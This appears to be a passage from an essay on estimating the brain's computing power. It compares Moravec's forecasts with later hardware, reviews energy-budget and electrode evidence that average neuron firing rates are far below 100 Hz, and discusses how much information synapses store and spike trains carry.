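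So 2010 was a date for hardware, but the book also forecast what machines would be able to do. The section that contains these dates is called "Human Equivalence in 40 Years", which points to 2028. A few pages later, Moravec describes a robot "half a century" ahead that reasons far better than people and sees and moves roughly as well as they do. A Social Science Research Council description of the book also says that he expected machines to equal humans in both reasoning and perception within forty years. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) summarised the forecast as humanlike performance on $10,000 personal computers in forty years, so he later remembered the date correctly but not the price.

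Moravec was no more consistent about AI in 1998. In the exchange with Hanson and others, he wrote of working patiently "towards AI around 2020", but his paper said that computers would match the last human skills, such as movement and social interaction, within another half century. Yudkowsky's date of 2010 is too early to match any of these statements. Yudkowsky's critics were right about that date, but Moravec did predict when AI would arrive as well as when the hardware would.

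Moravec forecast hardware progress well. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that performed more than 10^13 operations per second. It cost about $6 million, less than Moravec had allowed, and was running several years before his deadline. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed his higher figure of 10^14 operations per second in 2005. He had expected supercomputers to do so by about 2008.

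Cheap machines also met the 1988 forecast early. The $10,000 graphics chip that Carlsmith used as an example in 2020 performed about 10^14 FLOP/s, or 10^13 per $1,000, ten years ahead of the forecast. The 1998 target was more demanding, at 10^14 for $1,000 in the 2020s. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080 graphics card, released in January 2025 at a list price of $999, performs about 5.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s at standard 32-bit precision and more than 10^14 at the lower precision that neural networks usually use.

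These comparisons are generous to Moravec. A graphics card needs a computer around it, and reaches full speed only on work that splits into many identical calculations. Moravec was counting the instructions of a general-purpose processor, and by that measure a $1,000 computer still falls far short. One of his commenters, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen, had suggested specialised chips might make human-level hardware affordable much sooner. Moravec named graphics hardware as a good example, but thought the advantage of such chips might be "fleeting". That advantage has lasted, and it is largely why his forecast looks accurate.

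Memory has fallen much further behind. Moravec calculated that a brain with 100 trillion synapses stores the equivalent of 100 terabytes. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, about 6,000 times less.

Moravec's forecasts for robots were his least successful, even once the computing power he had asked for was available. In 1988 he expected a general-purpose household robot within ten years. In *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), he predicted that a thousandfold increase in computer power over the next decade would make reptile-like senses and movement possible. By 2000 he had moved the date to 2010, when he hoped that human-sized robots with lizard-like minds of 5,000 MIPS could run programs for almost any simple chore. Ordinary personal computers were faster than that by 2010, but nobody was selling such a robot.

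## Energy use and how rarely neurons fire

In 1989 Merkle also estimated an upper limit on the brain's operations from its energy supply and the energy each operation uses. Neuroscientists have since worked out these energy requirements in much more detail, and their results suggest that the average neuron fires far less often than the early authors assumed.

### Merkle's ceiling

Merkle calculated the cost of moving a spike along an insulated fibre. The fatty sheath around such a fibre has a gap about every millimetre, and the spike jumps from one gap to the next. At each jump the membrane discharges and recharges like a capacitor. Merkle put the capacitance at 9 × 10^-13 farads and the voltage at 0.11 volts, so one jump uses

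½ × (9 × 10^-13) × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules

The brain runs on about 25 watts, which he rounded down to 10 because much of that energy does no useful computing. Ten watts can power at most 2 × 10^15 jumps per second.

To convert jumps to synaptic events, Merkle needed the distance between synapses, which textbooks didn't normally give. He reasoned that a person recognises an image in about 100 milliseconds, which is long enough for a signal to cross at most 100 synapses in a row. In that time the signal travels about 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and a little further. That makes one synapse per millimetre, so the upper limit on synaptic events is also 2 × 10^15 per second.

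He left out several uses of energy on purpose. Thicker fibres and fibres without insulation use more energy per millimetre, and every spike involves other processes that also use energy. Including these would lower the ceiling, though he doubted it was wrong by more than a factor of ten. He also allowed no energy for the synapses themselves, which turned out to use the most.

Merkle assumed 10^15 synapses, so his ceiling allows each synapse an average of two events per second, a fifth of the 10 Hz he used when he counted synapses directly. Bostrom's 1998 estimate assumes 100 Hz and requires 5 × 10^16 events per second, 25 times Merkle's ceiling. That ceiling, which implies that 100 Hz is too high, had been in print for nine years.

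### What one spike costs

Most of the energy used for a spike goes to pumps that move charged atoms back across the membrane, both where the spike passes and in every neuron it affects. The pumps run on ATP, the molecule that delivers energy inside cells, and each ATP molecule supplies about 10^-19 joules.

*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) added up these uses of energy for rodents. Grey matter is the tissue that contains the neurons' cell bodies and most of their synapses. Attwell and Laughlin predicted that 47 percent of its signalling energy goes to spikes, 34 percent to the spikes' effects in the receiving neurons, and 13 percent to keeping neurons at their resting voltage, ready to fire.

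Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, scaled this energy budget up to the human cortex, where neurons are larger and have more connections. He assumed that the average neuron has 17,500 synapses and 100 millimetres of output fibre within the cortex. On these figures, one spike uses 2.4 × 10^9 ATP molecules, 3.3 times as many as in a rat. About half of that energy goes to the spike's effects on receiving neurons, and a third to carrying the spike along the fibre.

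Lennie then calculated how many spikes the cortex can afford:

1. Brain scans show that each gram of cortex uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per minute. One glucose molecule yields about 30 of ATP, so 475 grams of cortex has 3.4 × 10^21 ATP molecules to spend per minute.
2. Disabling the pumps with a drug cuts energy use by about half. The pumps therefore take 1.7 × 10^21 molecules per minute, and the rest goes mostly on upkeep, such as moving materials around the cell.
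3. Keeping neurons and their supporting cells at their resting voltage takes 1.3 × 10^21, which leaves the pumps 3.9 × 10^20 for spikes.
4. Each spike takes 2.2 × 10^9 molecules of pump energy, and the cortex has 1.9 × 10^10 neurons.

The average rate is therefore

3.9 × 10^20 / (60 × 1.9 × 10^10 × 2.2 × 10^9) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second

or about one spike every six seconds.

This result depends on a small difference between two large numbers, the energy the pumps receive and the energy they need when the neurons are at rest. If the pumps take 40 percent of the cortex's energy instead of 50, the average falls to 0.02 spikes per second. If they take 60 percent, it rises to 0.30. Lennie also varied his other inputs. The largest change came from the highest published figure for glucose consumption, which raised the average to 0.51.

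He also combined several generous assumptions: that synapses release transmitter only a quarter of the time, a quarter of the fibres have insulation, fibres and branches are 25 percent thicker than in rodents, the cortex burns a quarter more glucose, and the pumps get 60 percent of the energy. Even then, the average was only 0.94 spikes per second.

If cortical neurons fired an average of 1.8 times per second, the cortex would need more energy than the whole brain normally uses. At 13 times per second, it would need more than the whole body uses. At 100 times per second, it would need 79 times its normal energy, or about seven times what a resting adult consumes, since the cortex uses 44 percent of the brain's energy and the brain uses 20 percent of the body's.

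Merkle's estimate of the energy per synaptic event is also close to Lennie's, because two errors in it almost cancel. Carrying a spike along a millimetre of ordinary cortical fibre takes about 160 times the energy Merkle assumed, mainly because he chose the kind of fibre that uses the least energy. But the fibre has about 175 synapses per millimetre, where he assumed one. Lennie's figures give a total of about 1.4 × 10^-14 joules per synaptic event, less than three times Merkle's estimate.

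The bigger change is in how much energy is available. Merkle allowed 10 watts for carrying spikes, but in Lennie's budget, spikes use only about an eighth of the cortex's energy. Multiplying Lennie's two average rates by his numbers of neurons and synapses gives 5 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^14 synaptic events per second for the cortex. Bostrom's inputs gave 5 × 10^16 for the whole brain.

### Checks and revisions

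AI Impacts reviewed this calculation for forecasters in *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015). It noted that if essentially all of the energy went on signalling, Lennie's average would rise only about eightfold, to 1.3 spikes per second. The group had little confidence in the scaling from rats to humans, but thought the estimate was unlikely to be too low by much more than a factor of ten. It also mistook Lennie's switch from 2.4 × 10^9 to 2.2 × 10^9 molecules per spike for a small error. The lower figure leaves out the energy used to release and recycle transmitter, which does not come out of the pumps' share.

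A more serious problem was that Attwell and Laughlin used squid data to estimate how much energy a spike takes. They calculated the minimum number of charged atoms needed to produce a spike and multiplied it by four, because measurements on the squid's giant nerve fibre showed that much waste. Later experiments found that neurons in the mammalian cortex waste far less, so the multiplier should be about 1.24. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, redid the rodent budget with the new number, which lowered the spikes' share of signalling energy from 47 to 21 percent and raised the share spent on receiving neurons to 50 percent.

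If each spike uses less energy, neurons can fire more often on the same energy supply. The effect on Lennie's result is modest, though, because over half of the energy he assigned to each spike is used at the receiving neurons. Making the same correction to his figures raises the average from 0.16 to about 0.22 spikes per second. A 2025 review, *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, agrees that the classic budgets overestimated the energy used by spikes, but suggests that they underestimated the energy used to recycle the packets in which synapses store transmitter.

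Howarth and colleagues assumed an average firing rate of 4 Hz and calculated a total energy use of 27 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute. Measurements in rats range from 33 to 50. They thought the most likely reason for the shortfall was uncertainty about upkeep, which could use anywhere from a quarter to half of the total. A rat's brain therefore has enough energy for an average rate of a few spikes per second. Whether a human brain does too depends on how much more energy a human spike uses.

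Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, questioned the common belief that neurons in bigger brains use more energy. She compared three rodent and three primate species, including humans, and found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40 percent, while the number of neurons varied more than a thousandfold. This doesn't refute Lennie, since a human neuron whose spikes took more energy could use the same total by firing less often. But if a human spike takes no more energy than a rat's, human neurons could fire about as often as rat neurons.

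Her figures do give a rough upper limit on the firing rate without most of Lennie's steps. She estimated that a cortical neuron uses 1.5 × 10^-8 micromoles of glucose per minute, which yields about 4.5 × 10^9 ATP molecules per second. A neuron can't use all of this ATP for spikes, because it also needs energy for upkeep and to maintain its resting voltage. If it could, it would fire about twice per second using Lennie's estimate of the energy per spike. Using the estimate for rats, reduced in line with the 2012 revision, it would fire about ten times per second, which is still only a tenth of 100 Hz.

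A brain working on a demanding task uses only about 5 percent more energy than a brain at rest, according to a review by Jamadar's laboratory described in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025).

### What electrodes find

For decades, the usual method of recording directly from neurons gave a misleading picture of how often they fire. Experimenters pushed a metal electrode slowly through the cortex until it picked up vigorous spiking, then recorded from the neuron responsible, so they missed neurons that rarely fired. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* (2015) estimates that an electrode should be able to detect about a hundred neurons within 50 micrometres, yet researchers usually identify fewer than ten.

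The effect on an average can be large. Suppose that ten of the hundred neurons fire 10 times per second and the other ninety fire once every ten seconds. A researcher who finds only the first ten will report an average of 10 Hz, when the true average is about 1.1 Hz.

Researchers can avoid most of this bias by touching a single cell with the tip of a glass pipette, because they can then identify the cell whether or not it fires. Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, used this method to record from 145 neurons in awake rats. Without any sound, the median rate was 2.8 spikes per second and the mean was 4.9. The mean was higher because a few neurons fired much more than the rest, with 16 percent of the neurons producing half of all the spikes.

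Other recordings show the same inequality. Levenstein and Okun (2022), in *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*, estimated that about 15 percent of neurons in the sensory cortex of mice are practically silent, firing less than once every 100 seconds. Another 25 percent fire less than once per second, while the busiest 25 percent fire more than ten times per second. Their fitted curve implies an average of about 7 spikes per second across all neurons.

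They also compared pipettes with modern silicon probes, which researchers insert without first searching for active cells. The slower half of the neurons produced 8.7 percent of the spikes in the probe recordings and 4.1 percent in the pipette recordings, so the probes still miss some quiet cells. But Levenstein and Okun rejected an earlier suggestion that over 90 percent of cortical neurons are silent. Pipette recordings from one area of the mouse cortex had found only 14 silent neurons out of 106.

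In some regions, neurons fire much less often. *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration* (2016) reports pipette recordings from part of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, as rats explored. Of the 190 recordings, 163 were from silent neurons.

| Source | Tissue | Method | Average spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lennie, best estimate | Human cortex | Energy | 0.16 |
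| Lennie, generous assumptions | Human cortex | Energy | 0.94 |
| Hromádka and colleagues | Rat auditory cortex, no sound | Glass pipette | 4.9 |
| Levenstein and Okun | Mouse sensory cortex | Curve fitted to pipette recordings | About 7 |

The rodent averages are 5 to 40 times the human estimates. Part of the gap may be real, since a gram of human cortex uses only a third as much glucose as a gram of rat cortex. Sensory areas also use more energy than most of the cortex, so neurons there probably fire more than average. Lennie's best estimate could easily be several times too low, because it depends heavily on the pumps' share of the energy.

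A human average of around 1 Hz is a reasonable compromise, though it could be several times too high or too low. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception*, reached the same figure for the whole brain by dividing 10 watts among 10^15 synapses at 10^-14 joules per event. That isn't independent confirmation, because the energy per event is close to the one in Lennie's budget. But no plausible choice among these figures supports 100 Hz, since even the mouse average is 14 times lower.

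### Computing and communicating

Merkle's unit of work, a spike moving one millimetre, only carries a message and involves no calculation. In a later energy audit, researchers tried to separate communication from calculation.

Balasubramanian (2021), in *Brain power*, distinguishes communication from computation. Communication moves information from one place to another without changing it, as the optic nerve does between the eye and the brain. Computation turns inputs into a new output, as a neuron does when it combines the signals it receives and fires at a particular moment.

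In *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), Levy and Calvert estimated that long-distance communication uses more than 20 times as much energy in the cortex as computation. In a revised version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* (2021), they put computation at 0.1 watts and communication at 3.5 watts, a ratio of 35. Their estimate for computation halved within a year because they changed the accounting. It also depends on what they counted as computation. For example, they classed transmitter release as communication, although a forecaster who counts synaptic events would call it part of the operation.

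If the split is even roughly right, Merkle's method limits less than he supposed. It limits how many messages neurons can send, and therefore how many synaptic events can occur. It does little to limit how much computing a neuron does with each message, because that computing uses little energy. The energy budget therefore doesn't rule out an estimate of 1,000 FLOP per synaptic event, as opposed to one.

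### Sparse coding

If each spike uses so much energy, the brain has to represent the world with few of them. Lennie counted a neuron as sending a strong signal if it fired 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds. By his best estimate, the cortex has enough energy for only one neuron in 312 to do this at any moment, even if all the others stay silent.

Neuroscientists call this kind of representation sparse coding, and the idea is older than the energy budgets. Horace Barlow argued in 1961 and 1972 that the brain uses very few active neurons to represent what the senses detect. Much of what reaches the senses is redundant, because neighbouring points in a scene tend to look alike and most barely change from one moment to the next. A system that signals only what is new or unexpected can therefore use far fewer spikes.

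Levy, who later carried out the audit with Calvert, worked out an energy argument for sparse coding with Baxter in 1996. Having more neurons active allows more distinct patterns, but it also costs more. The best compromise depends on how expensive an active neuron is compared with a silent one. In a simple version of the argument, a fraction p of the neurons is active, and each active neuron costs r times as much extra as it costs to keep a neuron at rest. The information obtained per unit of energy is

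H(p) / (1 + r × p)

where H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p) is the most information, in bits, that one neuron can carry by being either active or silent.

If an active neuron used no more energy than a resting one, it would be best to have half the neurons active, which gives one bit each. Lennie found that a strongly active neuron uses more than 100 times as much energy as a resting one. With an energy ratio of r = 100, it is best to have about 3 percent of neurons active. Each neuron then carries only 0.19 bits, but each unit of energy yields about two and a half times as much information as it would with half of them active.

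Lennie calculated that if 3 percent of the neurons in an active region were signalling strongly, the energy supply would limit activity to less than a tenth of the cortex at once. He inferred that the brain must keep redirecting its limited energy to the regions the current task requires, and he saw attention as partly a way of managing this.

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed what a sparse code for vision might look like. They wrote a program that rebuilt small pieces of photographs by adding together features from a set that it had learned. It adjusted the features to minimise

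error in the rebuilt picture + λ × total activity

where λ sets how heavily the program penalises activity. After training on natural scenes, its features had become short edges at particular positions and angles, much like the patterns that excite neurons in the first visual area of the cortex. Nobody had told the program to look for edges. The result made sparse coding a plausible explanation for how these neurons respond, although it couldn't show how sparse the real code is.

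To measure how many neurons respond to sound at once, Hromádka and colleagues played tones, sweeps, bursts of noise and natural sounds to rats. They counted a neuron as strongly driven if its firing rate rose by more than 20 spikes per second, or one extra spike in 50 milliseconds. For every kind of sound, fewer than 5 percent of neurons were strongly driven at any instant. Only about 10 percent showed any detectable increase, and half did not respond to any of the sounds.

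The threshold of 20 is arbitrary, as they acknowledged, and some of the unresponsive neurons might have responded to other sounds. Still, their results are hard to reconcile with an average of 100 Hz, because even the neurons that counted as strongly driven often fired more slowly than that.

### Whether silence saves computing power

If neurons fire a hundred times less often than Bostrom assumed, a program that updates synapses only when spikes arrive needs a hundred times less computing to match the brain. With Bostrom's number of synapses and an average firing rate of 1 Hz, it handles 5 × 10^14 events per second. A program that updates every synapse each millisecond gets no such saving, because it still performs 5 × 10^17 updates per second, nearly all of them at synapses where no spike has arrived.

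Most AI systems work more like the second program. Zhou and colleagues note that modern networks typically process all their inputs and components at every step. Engineers can shrink a network by permanently removing weak connections. Zhou and colleagues call this static sparsity and cite an image-recognition network that became half the size and ran 1.8 times as fast.

That would be a poor way to take advantage of how rarely neurons fire, because a neuron that is silent now may be needed a moment later. Hromádka and colleagues concluded that small, constantly changing groups of highly active neurons represent sounds. Some differences in firing rate do last. Levenstein and Okun report that the neurons that fire fastest during sleep also tend to be among the fastest when the animal is awake. But removing the slow neurons would remove whatever they contribute on the rare occasions when they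 fire.

To save computation without removing neurons, a machine must decide separately for each input which operations to skip. Zhou and colleagues call this dynamic sparsity. Some chips skip any multiplication by zero, and some large language models send each piece of text through only a few of their sub-networks. Skipping individual units saves the most arithmetic but makes the work irregular. Skipping whole blocks keeps the work more regular, but a block has to run even if only one unit in it matters.

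Working out which units should be active can also take a lot of computing. Olshausen and Field's program represented each picture with few active features, but it found them by repeatedly adjusting the whole set until further changes stopped improving the result. Counting only the features active at the end would leave out most of the computation.

Between spikes, a neuron's voltage drifts and the effects of its inputs fade, and both affect whether the next input makes it fire. In simple models, a program can wait for the next spike and calculate these changes in one step, but detailed models need continuous updating. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, says the standard detailed model of how spikes arise requires about 1.2 million FLOP per second for each section of a neuron, whether or not the neuron fires.

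This comes to 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons of one section each. If each synaptic event adds one FLOP, the total is 1.7 × 10^17 FLOP/s at a firing rate of 100 Hz and 1.2 × 10^17 at 1 Hz, so a hundredfold drop in the rate reduces the estimate by less than a third. The low firing rate greatly reduces the estimate only if simple neuron models are good enough.

Rare firing also reduces information less than it reduces the number of spikes. By the formula above, going from half the neurons active to 3 percent cuts the number of active neurons about 17-fold, but it cuts the information the neurons can carry only about fivefold. Each remaining spike therefore carries more information, and a computer may have to process it more precisely.

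Infrequent firing doesn't reduce the memory a machine needs, because it has to store the strength of every synapse whether or not the synapse is in use. It also has to fetch those strengths when a spike arrives. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) cites figures showing that computer hardware uses about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10^-14 joules) to add two numbers and 1.3 nanojoules to fetch them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much. At those energies, the additions for 5 × 10^14 synaptic events per second would need only 10 watts, the same as Merkle's allowance for the brain, but fetching the numbers separately for each event would need 650 kilowatts.

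Computers that run ordinary neural networks save energy by fetching a number from memory once and using it for many inputs. This is harder when each input activates a different small set of neurons. The brain largely avoids this fetching because it stores the strength of each synapse in the synapse itself, where the spike arrives.

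## What a synapse stores and what it transmits

In 2015 neuroscientists estimated that the strength of a synapse holds about 4.7 bits. This is information the synapse stores, whether or not a spike arrives. Bostrom's 1998 calculation assumed that each spike carries 5 bits across the synapse, so the 2015 estimate doesn't support his figure, even though the two numbers are close.

An estimate of the brain's computing power has to distinguish three quantities: the number of bits stored in the strength of a synapse, the number of bits per second carried by a train of spikes, and the number of operations a computer performs per spike when it imitates the synapse.

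### Measuring what a synapse stores

*Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) examined how precisely the brain sets a synapse's strength by comparing pairs of synapses that join the same output fibre to the same branch of the same receiving neuron. Both synapses in a pair receive the same spikes and share the receiving neuron's firing history. If experience determines strength, they should end up equally strong, and any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets it.

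The team measured the size of synapses in electron-microscope images of thin slices of rat hippocampus, because such images can't show a synapse's strength. These synapses sit on spines, small knobs on the receiving neuron's branches, and a spine with a larger head usually has a stronger synapse.

"Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity" (Bartol et al., 2015) compared the spine head volumes of 17 pairs of synapses from three rats. In each pair, both synapses connected the same fibre to the same dendritic branch. The paper calculated each pair's coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the two volumes divided by their mean. The median was 0.083, so in a typical pair the larger head was less than a fifth bigger than the smaller one. Synapses from one fibre onto different branches, which had different histories, matched no better in size than random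 pairs.

Head volumes covered a 60-fold range. To count the distinct sizes within it, Bartol and colleagues required that an ideal observer could tell neighbouring sizes apart 69 percent of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception. With a CV of 0.083, each size then has to be about 17 percent larger than the one below it. The number of sizes is

log(60) / log(1.17) ≈ 26

and log2(26) ≈ 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76 percent leaves 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, so the choice of threshold makes little difference.

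Several members of the team later reanalysed tissue from one of the rats. *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024) sorted 288 spine heads by size and started a new group whenever the next head differed from the smallest in the current group by more than the typical difference between the two heads of a pair. This gave 24 groups. A synapse's size would hold log2(24) ≈ 4.6 bits if all 24 were equally common, but some are more common than others, which makes the size easier to guess and reduces the figure to 4.1 bits.

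Their CV was 0.12 rather than 0.083, probably mostly because of a standard correction for small samples, which multiplies the CV of a pair by √2. More importantly, they counted only sizes that occur in the sample, whereas the older method assumed that sizes fill the whole range without gaps. An earlier study of the same part of the hippocampus had found one exceptionally large spine head. Extending the range to include it raises the older method's count from 26 sizes to 39, but the new method's only from 24 to 25.

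In *Upgrading brain storage* (2024), a Salk Institute press release, Terrence Sejnowski, who worked on the new study, said the brain can store ten times more information than scientists had thought. But the study's estimate is slightly lower than his team's 2015 estimate. It is four to five times the single bit that an on-off switch would store.

*Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* (Karbowski and Urban, 2023) reports lower figures of 1.9 to 3.4 bits across many mammals and brain regions, and 2.7 to 2.8 bits for spine volume in the rat hippocampus. Karbowski and Urban had no pairs to compare, so they took the spread of sizes from published measurements and made an assumption about how finely a spine can control its size, based on random fluctuations in the number of molecules of actin, the protein that gives a spine its shape.

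Their formula uses the same step for every spine in a region, regardless of size. Samavat and colleagues' spine heads had an average volume of 0.031 cubic micrometres, and the formula gives them a step of about 0.0125 cubic micrometres, or 40 percent of that average. Half of the heads are smaller than 0.018 cubic micrometres, so steps that large hardly distinguish them. Bartol and colleagues' steps are 17 percent of each head's own size, which divides the small heads much more finely.

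The pairs are better evidence because they let researchers measure the imprecision that Karbowski and Urban had to assume. Changing that assumption by half alters their result by up to 40 percent. Karbowski and Urban also found that spine length holds 4 to 5 bits, more than spine volume does. But Bartol and colleagues found that spine neck length matched poorly within pairs, which suggests that much of the variation in spine length is noise rather than stored information.

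Even the better evidence is limited. The sample of seventeen pairs is small and comes from one region of the rat brain, and Samavat and colleagues report a standard error of more than five for their estimate of 24 sizes. The studies also use size as a stand-in for strength and leave out synapses that aren't on spines.

The brain may also store information in other ways. Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues (2014) calculated in *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* that a network can store much more per synapse if it can also grow new synapses and remove useless ones. Measuring the size of existing synapses doesn't capture this extra capacity. Cook (2026) doubts in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* that synapses hold lasting memories at all, partly because the hippocampus replaces most of its spines every two weeks. He proposes instead that memories depend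 on which genes a neuron keeps active, but acknowledges that this is speculative.

The disagreement over bits per synapse matters fairly little to a forecaster. With 10^14 synapses, 1.9 bits each comes to 24 terabytes, and 4.7 bits each comes to 59 terabytes. Bostrom's separate guess that a synapse needs about one byte of memory gives 100 terabytes. These figures affect how much memory a machine needs and how it compares with AI models that store their own connection strengths, but not how fast it has to run.

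### When a spike releases nothing

A synapse can hold its strength precisely and still transmit unreliably. When a spike reaches the end of a fibre, the ending often releases no transmitter, so the receiving neuron gets no signal. The chance that a spike releases any transmitter is called the release probability. If it is 0.1, nine spikes out of ten have no effect on the receiving neuron. Weak synapses fail to release transmitter more often than strong ones.

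Bartol and colleagues wondered how such unreliable synapses could end up so closely matched in size. They suggested that each synapse averages its activity over time, and calculated how many spikes this would take. If n spikes arrive and each has a probability p of causing a release, the average number of releases is np and the standard deviation is √(np(1−p)). Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives the CV, and solving for n gives

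n = (1 − p) / (p × CV²)

For a CV of 0.083, a synapse with a release probability of 0.1 needs 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.0069), or 1,306 spikes. At one spike per second, that takes about 22 minutes. A release probability of 0.5 reduces the number to 145 spikes, or about two and a half minutes. With Samavat and colleagues' CV of 0.12, a synapse with a release probability of 0.1 still needs 625 spikes. These are minimums, because release failure is only one source of variation in synapses.

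The same statistics apply to reading a synapse's strength from its responses. One response reveals very little about which of 26 strengths a synapse has, and Bartol and colleagues concluded that one spike is not enough to read out the stored information. The 4.7 bits therefore affect how much influence the synapse's spikes have over many minutes, but they aren't transmitted each time the synapse is active.

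Bartol and colleagues suggest that release failure saves energy, and compare it to dropout, in which engineers randomly switch off parts of an artificial network while training it so that it doesn't fit its training examples too closely. If the randomness is useful, a program that imitates the brain may have to generate a random number for every synaptic event. If it is only noise, the program can multiply each synapse's strength by its release probability in advance and do no extra work when a spike arrives.

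### How much a spike train can carry

All spikes from a neuron are alike, so the message lies in when they occur. Suppose a neuron fires once per second on average, and divide time into bins of 10 milliseconds, short enough to hold at most one spike. Each bin has a 1 percent chance of containing a spike. By the formula used earlier for active and silent neurons, the most information one bin can carry is

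H(0.01) = −0.01 × log2(0.01) − 0.99 × log2(0.99) ≈ 0.081 bits

There are 100 bins in a second, so the train carries at most about 8 bits per second. Bostrom's calculation gave each synapse 100 signals per second at 5 bits each, or 500 bits per second.

The ceiling depends on the firing rate and on how precisely the timing of a spike matters:

| Firing rate | Bin | Most bits per second | Most bits per spike |
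|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 10 ms | 8 | 8 |
| 1 Hz | 1 ms | 11 | 11 |
| 10 Hz | 10 ms | 47 | 4.7 |
| 100 Hz | 1 ms | 469 | 4.7 |

A neuron that fires 100 times per second could therefore carry close to five bits per spike if the timing of each spike mattered to the millisecond. But Bostrom assumed time steps of 10 milliseconds, and a yes-or-no signal with steps of that length can carry at most 100 bits per second. If the neuron fired 100 evenly spaced spikes per second, every step would contain one, and the spikes would carry no information.

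Real neurons transmit less information than the theoretical maximum because their spikes are partly noise and partly predictable. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) cite measurements of about 2 bits per spike in many species and over a wide range of firing rates. They estimate that a cortical neuron firing a few times per second transmits about 10 bits per second, while Levy and Calvert estimate about 7.

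Release failure reduces the information each synapse transmits. In the 1 Hz example, if a quarter of spikes cause a release, the maximum falls from 8 bits per second to about 1.7. At a release probability of 0.1, it falls to about 0.7. These figures assume that synapses never release transmitter without a spike. Such releases would reduce them further.

Bostrom's total for the brain also counts each neuron's message 5,000 times, once for every synapse. The copies differ because each synapse fails on different spikes, but these random failures add no information to the message. Counting each neuron's message once gives at most 10^11 × 8 = 8 × 10^11 bits per second, about 300,000 times less than Bostrom's unrounded product. A factor of 5,000 comes from counting copies, and the remaining factor of about 60 comes from his higher estimate of how much information a spike train can carry.

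### Why bits are not operations

The number of bits a system transmits puts no useful limit on how much computation it does to produce them, so it doesn't follow that a computer could match the brain with 8 × 10^11 operations per second.

Producing a few bits of output can take a lot of computing. ResNet-152, the image-recognition network in Carlsmith's training example, assigns each picture to one of 1,000 categories, which yields about 10 bits if the categories are equally likely. It uses about 10^10 FLOP per picture, or about a billion FLOP per bit. A chess program that picks one of 32 legal moves produces 5 bits. Moravec estimated that Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, so spending one minute on a move took the equivalent of nearly 2 × 10^14 instructions.

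Moving many bits can also require no computing, as in the optic nerve. Zheng and Meister estimate that the nerve can carry up to about 100 megabits per second, from a million fibres at 50 spikes per second and 2 bits per spike. But computing often reduces the number of bits. The eye's six million cones can together produce about 1.6 gigabits per second, and the retina reduces this by more than nine-tenths before the signal reaches the nerve.

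The number of bits a synapse stores is also a poor guide to how many operations are needed to simulate it. The simplest simulation does one addition per arriving spike, whether the synapse's strength has 4 possible values or 26. A more detailed simulation may need hundreds of operations per spike, and we can't tell from the number of bits stored or transmitted how much detail is necessary.

### Ten bits per second

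Zheng and Meister focus mainly on the bit rate of a whole person, which they estimate at about 10 bits per second. One of their examples is an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, and the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

They found similar rates in tasks that depend less on the fingers. A champion at solving Rubik's cube blindfolded studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before starting. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in roughly 12 bits per second. A record holder who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Their full list runs from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The rates are typically on the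 order of 10 bits per second, though several everyday activities exceed that, including speech at 39.

These figures depend on a task that defines which differences count. When someone types, pressing a different key changes the text, but pressing the same key harder does not. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate covers only information that changes the outcome of the task. A typist's posture, breathing and eye movements contribute almost nothing to it, although the brain has to control them too.

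Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included unconscious work such as standing, walking and recovering from a stumble. He accepted the figure for conscious tasks, calling that part "airtight" (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). The neuroscientist Anthony Zador also described the result to Scientific American as a speed limit on conscious thought.

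Paradromics, a brain-implant company with a commercial interest in high data rates, tried to put a number on the missing movements. It took 14 groups of joints, allowed each ten positions and recorded them ten times per second:

14 × log2(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

This calculation gives too high a number because it treats every position as equally likely at every moment. A knee that is straight now will probably still be nearly straight a tenth of a second later, and joints move together. But a more detailed description of the body would raise the number, so nobody yet has a good figure for movement as a whole. Sauerbrei's objection is still serious for a forecaster who wants a machine to do everything a brain does, since that includes balance and movement.

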